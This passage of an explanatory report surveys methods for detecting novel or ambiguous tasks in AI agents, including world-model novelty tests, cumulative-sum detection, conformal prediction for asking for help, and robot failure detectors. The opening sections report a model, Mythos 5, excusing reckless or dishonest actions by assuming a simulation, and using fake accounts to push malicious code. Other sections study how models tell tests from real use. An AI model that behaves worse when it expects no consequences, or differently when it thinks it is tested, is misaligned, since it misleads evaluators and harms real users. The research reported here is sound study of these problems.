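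Anthropic looked for the cause in its training and found no single cause. Many training environments are simulations, so a model that assumes a simulation whenever it is unsure will usually be right during training. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that a website or application was fake. Those websites and applications were indeed fake, so the assumption fails only after training. The same is true of inferring the task from data collectors' actions, which do identify it in recorded data.

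Anthropic had also trained a version of Mythos 5 on tasks that were impossible to complete, where the only rewarded behaviour was to accept failure. It released a version trained without these tasks because employees found it more usable, and now considers that a mistake. In a later experiment, adding a wider range of such training lowered the average score for biased reasoning to about 2.8, compared with about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Most older Claude models scored worse, between about 4.5 and 5.9, so biased reasoning as measured here doesn't explain why Mythos 5 did so badly in the simulated hacking exercise.

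### How well models can tell a test from real use

The Claude incidents involved the danger that a model will mistake real use for a test and behave worse because it expects no consequences. Researchers usually worry that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. Both problems could affect the same results. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they realised they were being tested.

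*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use when asked, with 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered several questions about whether a transcript came from a test, and the transcript's score was the share of "test" answers. The paper reports the chance that a random test transcript would score higher than a random real one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

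The models sometimes mistook real sessions for tests and sometimes failed to recognise tests. In a separate experiment with real coding sessions, six models gave "test" answers 41% of the time when a Claude model had produced the session, 53% for GPT models and 60% for Gemini models. Much of this difference came from the style of the replies rather than from what the users had asked for. GPT-5.4 almost never recognised some software and business tests when asked about the motivation behind them, though it usually did when asked where they came from.

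One business test was a request for a financial spreadsheet, with a note that someone would grade the final message. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro took the note as proof that the request was a test. GPT-5.4 reasoned that real work is also reviewed, and judged the request to be real. It was wrong, but its argument was reasonable, because the transcript alone doesn't always show whether a task is a test.

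The percentages don't show how often models suspect a test during ordinary work. Asking about tests may itself make a model more suspicious, and Li and colleagues couldn't check whether the models answered honestly. The ranking measure is less sensitive to the added suspicion, because an equal rise for all transcripts doesn't change their order.

Even a fairly accurate model would mistake a lot of real use for tests if tests were rare. Suppose one session in a hundred is a test, and a model identifies 90% of tests and 20% of real sessions as tests. Only about 4% of the sessions it identifies as tests would actually be tests. In a hacking exercise, though, a model that has to capture a flag is probably in a test, at least at the start. The hard part for Mythos 5 was noticing when that was no longer a safe assumption.

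Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, separated two kinds of clue, the realism of the environment and the task itself. They summarised the tasks from real coding sessions at UK AISI and recreated them in a simulated environment. When Claude models saw a real session and a simulated one side by side, most did no better than chance at identifying the simulation. The best, a preview version of Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

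The same models easily recognised simulations that gave them an opportunity to sabotage safety research. They often gave as their reason that the situation was unusually sensitive or high-stakes. This is a reasonable clue as long as such situations mostly occur in tests. But a model that relies on it would be most likely to mistake real use for a test when the stakes are high and the mistake could do the most harm.

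A model may also recognise a test when asked but not think of it unprompted. Across the institute's scenarios, the preview of Opus 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% and 36.3% of cases, respectively. Souly and colleagues note that the models often raised the possibility, then continued the task and later reasoned as if the situation were real.

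## Methods for noticing that a task is new or unclear

Copies of Mythos 5 that saw each result on its own judged the evidence far better than the model had during its run. Novelty detection similarly runs a separate test alongside the agent to check whether the current task or conditions differ from all known ones, regardless of what the agent has concluded. BPR+ does this with a threshold on its rewards. Other methods check predictions of what the agent will observe next, so they can detect a change before rewards fall.

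Such a test is little use when the task is familiar but unclear. If someone asks a robot to heat "the bowl" and there are two bowls, nothing about the scene is new. The robot has to recognise that both readings are plausible and ask which bowl the person means.

### Predictions that stop matching the world

A world model is a network that predicts what an agent will observe next from past events and the agent's actions. If the environment changes, the predictions get worse. The usual method flags a change when the prediction error passes a threshold, but choosing that threshold requires a rough idea of how large the errors will be.

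Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, avoid the choice by comparing quantities that the world model can already compute. Their agent compresses each image $x$ into a short code $z$ and keeps a memory $h$ of earlier events. The test treats an observation as normal as long as

$$D\big(p(z|h,x)\,\|\,p(z|h)\big) \le D\big(p(z|h,x)\,\|\,p(z|h_0)\big) - D\big(p(z|h,x)\,\|\,p(z|h_0,x)\big)$$

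Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $h_0$ is an empty memory. The left side is the model's surprise, meaning how much its estimate after seeing the image differs from its prediction from memory. The right side is how much the image alone improves on having no information. In a familiar environment, memory predicts most of what the image shows, so the left side is small. A novelty tends to raise the left side and lower the right.

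Zollicoffer and colleagues changed video games and simulated robots in ways the agents had not seen in training, and ran 300 episodes of each change. They compared their test with RIQN, an older detector from Danesh and Fern's *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021). RIQN uses several networks to predict each feature of the next observation and tracks the prediction errors. In the table, AUC is the chance that a changed step scores higher than a normal one, so guessing would give 0.5.

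| Change | World-model test, average delay in steps | AUC | RIQN, average delay in steps | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars become invisible (Freeway) | 0.01 or less | 0.99 or more | 2.9 | 0.94 |
| Floors swap places (Kangaroo) | 9.9 | 0.79 | 166.3 | 0.54 |
| Boxer loses the use of an arm | 52.6 | 0.71 | 347.5 | 0.51 |
| Four-legged robot, low damping | 89.8 | 0.51 | 94.3 | 0.43 |
| Four-legged robot, high damping | 112.9 | 0.51 | 103.0 | 0.49 |

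The world-model test had a false-alarm rate of 1% or less in every unchanged environment. RIQN's averaged about 30%, so some of its fast detections are less impressive than they look. When a cart balancing a pole had high damping, RIQN responded within 1.7 steps, but its AUC was 0.52 and its false-alarm rate on that task was as high as 68%.

Both methods failed when the four-legged robot's damping (how quickly its movement dies away) changed. The agents worked from images, and the change probably made little difference from one image to the next.

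A situation can be new to an agent's model even when the task has not changed. Zollicoffer and colleagues trained an agent to walk from the left of a small map through a door to a goal on the right, then disabled the goal. They counted only contact with the disabled goal as novel, but the alarm often went off at the door instead, apparently because the agent had seldom looked through it from certain positions. The alarm's accuracy was 0.49, and rose to 0.91 when the agent had trained from both sides of the map. Narrow training therefore causes false alarms as well as misidentified tasks.

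### How many alarms come in time

A good AUC doesn't guarantee that an alarm will be useful. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, tested this with a simulated robot arm that had learned to move a box to a target. They changed the box in five ways, ran 100 episodes of each, and counted as accidents those in which the arm dropped the box on the floor or from more than 10 centimetres above the table. They then replayed each accident, stopping the arm earlier and earlier, to see whether that could have prevented it.

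The table also gives results for PEDM, an earlier detector by Haider and others. PEDM predicts the next state with an ensemble of networks and measures the error.

| Change | Accidents in 100 episodes | Preventable by stopping | Accidents PEDM detected early enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 52 | 51 | 98% |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 30 | 30 | 43% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 36 | 32 | 81% |
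| Box near the edge of the table | 12 | 11 | 75% |
| Box that moves by itself | 68 | 27 | 29% |

PEDM had an average AUC of 0.90, but on average it raised an alarm in time for only 65% of accidents. For two other detectors with almost the same AUC, the figures were 52% and 55%. With the moving box, even a perfect detector would have scored only 40%, because stopping the arm couldn't prevent the other accidents.

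The three detectors also raised alarms in 81–85% of cases where no accident called for one. Many of those alarms correctly detected a change that wasn't dangerous, because a novelty detector can't determine whether the old policy will still work. For example, the arm still got the heavy box to its target in 82 of 100 episodes.

### Why an ensemble can agree on a wrong answer

PEDM and RIQN compare an ensemble's predictions with what happens. A detector can also compare the members' predictions with each other, which works before the outcome is known. Networks trained separately on the same data tend to agree where data were plentiful and differ where data were scarce.

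The networks' mistakes aren't independent, which weakens this method. Suppose each of five networks is wrong 20% of the time. If the mistakes were independent, all five would be wrong together about three times in 10,000. But if a gap in the shared training data causes every mistake, all five are wrong together 20% of the time, possibly with the same answer. This is why the reward models in the offline example with three tasks agreed on a wrong answer.

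Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, observed something similar with a language model that planned for a robot. They asked it to choose the next step 20 times, with different randomly chosen examples in the prompt, and used each option's share of the votes as the model's confidence in it. This often worked well, though it took 20 times as much computation. But varying the prompt does not correct a misunderstanding that the model has under every prompt. In some scenarios, none of the 20 prompts led to the right option, so its confidence was zero and no adjustment of the threshold could recover it.

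### Adding up small errors

An error can be too small to notice at any one step and still be significant if it persists. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up errors over time. Suppose a predictor's error $x_t$ normally has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a change of task would raise the mean to 1. The test keeps a running total

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - 0.5)$$

and raises an alarm when the total reaches 5. Errors of 0.3, 1.4, 0.9 and 1.6, for instance, take it from 0 to 0, 0.9, 1.3 and 2.4.

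Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that the best amount to subtract is half the shift one wants to detect. For two normal distributions with means 1 and 0, each observation adds exactly $x_t - 0.5$ to the log odds that the mean has changed. The total therefore tracks the evidence for a change, with a floor at zero. Without the floor, a long normal period would build up evidence against a change that later observations would have to overcome, as happened with the agent that had played 500 rounds against the same opponent.

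Before the change, each step lowers the total by 0.5 on average, unless it is already near zero. After the change, each step raises it by 0.5 on average, so it takes about 10 steps to reach the threshold of 5. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives a lower bound of $e^5$, or about 148 steps, on the average time to a false alarm.

A version that checks for shifts in both directions actually does better, with a false alarm every 465 steps on average, according to JMP, a maker of statistical software. Checking only for increases would roughly double that interval. The table gives the average number of steps to an alarm for the two-way version and for a chart that tests each observation separately.

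| Size of the shift, in standard deviations | Each observation separately | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (every alarm is false) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 0.75 | 82 | 17 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |

The golfing robot on the 162-yard hole needed a test like this. Its 3-iron shots landed on average 8 yards, or 1.1 standard deviations, beyond its prediction. A cumulative sum with these settings would have raised an alarm after eight or nine of them, while the robot was becoming nearly certain of the wrong hole. The robot gets only three shots, so the alarm would still have come too late.

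Making false alarms much rarer adds little delay. Raising the threshold by 2.3 makes the guaranteed time between false alarms ten times longer and adds about 4.6 steps to the delay. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the test to text from language models, cites a classical result that no method can do much better when false alarms must be very rare. The minimum delay is roughly the logarithm of the required time between false alarms, divided by the evidence from each step. Detection therefore takes longer when a new task looks almost like an old one, because each step provides very little evidence.

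### Changes that simple detectors miss

Accumulating evidence helps only if the measured quantity changes. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark built around this problem. The benchmark adds random noise to simulated environments throughout, and at some point makes each disturbance depend on earlier ones without changing the noise's overall size. A smudge on a camera lens has a similar effect, because it distorts successive readings in the same way.

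Nasvytis and colleagues' own detector, DEXTER, calculates many statistics from the last 10 observations, including how strongly each reading resembles earlier ones. It then measures how easily random splits of the data isolate these statistics from those of normal examples. Nasvytis and colleagues also added a cumulative sum to both DEXTER and PEDM. In the table, an undetected change counts as about 200 steps, the length of an episode.

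| Environment and change | PEDM, AUC | PEDM, steps to detect | DEXTER, AUC | DEXTER, steps to detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole, noise becomes correlated | 0.60 | 133 | 0.89 | 13 |
| Cart and pole, actions slightly rescaled | 0.59 | 153 | 0.76 | 45 |
| Cart and pole, actions severely rescaled | 0.94 | 1.7 | 0.64 | 50 |
| Robot arm, severe noise in its actions | 0.99 | 53 | 0.62 | 130 |
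| Robot arm, noise correlated at every second step | 0.51 | 194 | 0.63 | 197 |

PEDM performed close to chance on most of the correlated noise. It measures the error of one prediction at a time, and those errors had hardly grown, so adding them up helped little. It detected severe changes much faster than DEXTER, which needs several observations to calculate its statistics. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest running both, which seems right, though the last row shows a change that neither would have detected in time.

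Prediction errors can also rise when nothing is wrong. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that they typically rise late in an episode or when a robot touches something, which can cause a false alarm. One remedy is to vary the alarm threshold over the episode to match normal runs, as *FailureSpot* (2026) does for robot arms.

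### Conformal prediction and the decision to ask

Ren and colleagues' main method, KnowNo, is for unclear instructions. In one example, a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. A language model proposes four next steps, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives a probability to each of the five.

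The model's probabilities may be badly wrong, so KnowNo doesn't take them at face value. It uses conformal prediction, which sets a cut-off from cases where the right answer is known:

1. For each of $N$ calibration cases, calculate a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option.
2. Sort the scores and take the one in position $(N+1)(1-\epsilon)$, rounded up, where $\epsilon$ is the acceptable error rate. With 99 cases and a 10% error target, this is the 90th smallest score.
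3. In a new case, keep every option whose score is no higher than the cut-off.
4. Act if exactly one option remains, and otherwise ask a person.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.7, for example, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.3. It asks if the plastic bowl has a probability of 0.5 and the metal one 0.4, because it keeps both, but goes ahead if the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.1, because it keeps only the plastic bowl.

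The guarantee comes from a counting argument. If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. So there is at least a 90% chance that the score is no higher than the cut-off and the right option stays on the list. The argument doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate, but with a worse model the robot has to ask for help more often. In a kitchen test with a target of 85%, plans were right 87% of the time with both PaLM-2L and GPT-3.5, but the robot needed help in 67% of cases with PaLM-2L and 86% with GPT-3.5.

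In a harder test, a physical arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, and the prompt stated only some of them. The arm succeeded in 74% of trials, close to the 75% target, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. But it asked at 58% of steps, and at least once in 92% of trials.

The 90% is also an average, so a robot could meet it while getting every case of some unusual kind wrong, as long as those cases made up no more than a tenth of the total. And the counting argument fails if the new case doesn't resemble the calibration cases, which is what happens with a new task. The model may then give a wrong step a probability of 0.95, which leaves only one option, so the robot doesn't ask.

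### Failure detectors for robot arms

KnowNo assumed that the robot could carry out whatever step it chose. More recent detectors monitor vision-language-action models while they control the robot. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network on the robot model's internal activity in successful and failed episodes, sets a conformal threshold, and tests the detector on tasks left out of training.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, tested such thresholds across 14 runs. A standard conformal threshold met its false-alarm target in 57–71% of runs on familiar tasks and at most 21% on unfamiliar ones. Their own detector, VLA-TuG, looks for a threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate below a set maximum and detects at least a set share of failures before they happen. If no threshold does both,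 it reports that it can't meet the targets.

That happened in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs, depending on the targets. In the remaining runs, VLA-TuG met its false-alarm target every time on familiar tasks and 40–86% of the time on unfamiliar ones. Some of the improvement may come from leaving out the hardest runs, but a detector that refuses in advance is safer than one that misses its target without warning.

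VLA-TuG also learns only from what happens before each failure, because what happens afterward doesn't help predict it. The next table gives the share of failures detected in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. STAC is an older method that checks whether the robot's planned movements are consistent.

| Test episodes | VLA-TuG | SAFE | STAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 68% | 63% | 25% |
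| Tasks that need a skill absent from training | 39% | 30% | 22% |

VLA-TuG and SAFE each detected 40% of failures on new tasks that used familiar skills, far fewer than on familiar tasks. When the skill was new too, only SAFE's detection rate clearly fell further.

These detectors predict failure, whatever its cause. An arm that reaches steadily for the wrong object makes consistent plans, so it would probably pass STAC's test. A detector trained on failures can catch this mistake if its training examples include similar mistakes. In one demonstration, an arm told to put a bowl in the left-hand compartment of a drainer was about to use the right-hand one. VLA-TuG raised an alarm before the arm let go, and correcting the arm's path led to success. Podolinsky and colleagues offer this as an illustration and didn't measure how often it works.

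*VLA-FAIL* (2026) detects failures without needing examples of them, by measuring how unusual the robot model's internal activity is. *VLA-Scope* (2026) includes a method for guessing, from the first image and the instruction, what kind of unfamiliar situation the robot is in. A check this early could prevent a wrong start, but it would have less evidence than a later check.

### Whether language-model agents ask

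A language-model agent can ask the user a question at any time if its software allows it. *LHAW* (2026) tests this by removing information from long tasks and giving the agent a tool for asking about it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) studied three models on some of these tasks, with 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they asked, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through on average, and Sonnet 4.5 50%. By then an agent may have done a lot of work on the wrong task. All three models are about a year old, so newer ones may behave differently.

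*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined which kind of missing information does the most damage. It used a complete version of each of 48 computer tasks, plus six versions of each in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. Five models from 2026 attempted them in 20,160 runs, using four harnesses (the software that manages an agent's context and tools).

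Unclear goals lowered the share of completed tasks by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear constraints lowered it by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that respected the intended constraints fell by 73.0 points. Unclear context mainly increased the agents' token use, by an average of 66,600 tokens per run.

To estimate how much the agents' questions could have helped, Huang and colleagues then replaced each run that contained a question with the same system's average result on the complete version of the task. This recovered some of the unfinished work but left most of the constraint violations. An agent with an unclear goal gets stuck, which gives it a reason to ask, but one that doesn't know about a restriction can finish the job without any sign that something is missing.

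Compliance fell sharply partly because the scoring required agents to respect restrictions that nobody had told them about. A person might have broken some of them too, but real users also leave out restrictions, as did the prompts in the Claude hacking exercises. How often the agents asked questions, and how much asking would have helped, varied more between harnesses than between models, so developers may be able to improve this without training a new model.

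### What to do after an alarm

The right response to an alarm depends on how likely it is to be correct, which depends on how common failures are. Suppose a detector catches 80% of failures in time and gives a false alarm in 20% of successful episodes. If 100 of 1,000 episodes would fail, it raises 80 correct alarms and 180 false ones, so 31% are correct. Stopping at every alarm is then worthwhile only if a failure is more than about three times as bad as a stop, assuming that stopping always prevents the failure. If only 10 of 1,000 episodes would fail, 4% of alarms are correct and a failure has to be about 26 times as bad as a stop.

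Stopping is the simplest response, but the agent has to stop early enough, and stopping has to be safe. In Haider and colleagues' tests, the arm had to stop an average of 10 to 20 steps before an accident, depending on the change. Even then, stopping could have prevented only 151 of the 198 accidents. It also leaves the task undone until someone finds out what has changed, and operators will be tempted to switch off the detector if the machine stops too often.

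Asking lets the agent continue the task but takes up a person's time, and a robot that needs help in 92% of trials saves its owner little effort. KnowNo's guarantee also assumes that the person always answers correctly. Asking is most useful when someone nearby knows the answer and the agent can ask before doing anything irreversible. It helps less with a change such as altered friction, which the user may not have noticed either.

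An agent can also explore, either to find out which known task it is on or to learn a new one. Test moves did BPR+ little harm in a repeated game, but it needed many rounds to learn a new response. A robot arm that experiments with an unfamiliar object may break the object. Exploration is therefore best suited to simulations and to actions the agent can undo.

Switching to a cautious policy avoids some of these problems. A self-driving car can slow down or park at the side of the road, and SafeAdapt-Poker returns to a safe strategy, giving up the extra winnings from a weak opponent. Podolinsky and colleagues suggest choosing the response according to the likely failure. VLA-TuG lists three possible failures, and the robot could prepare for the most dangerous one by stopping, trying again or handing over to a person. A cautious policy still has to be safe in the conditions that set off the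 alarm. A car can park safely at the roadside, for example, only if it has correctly identified the side of the road.
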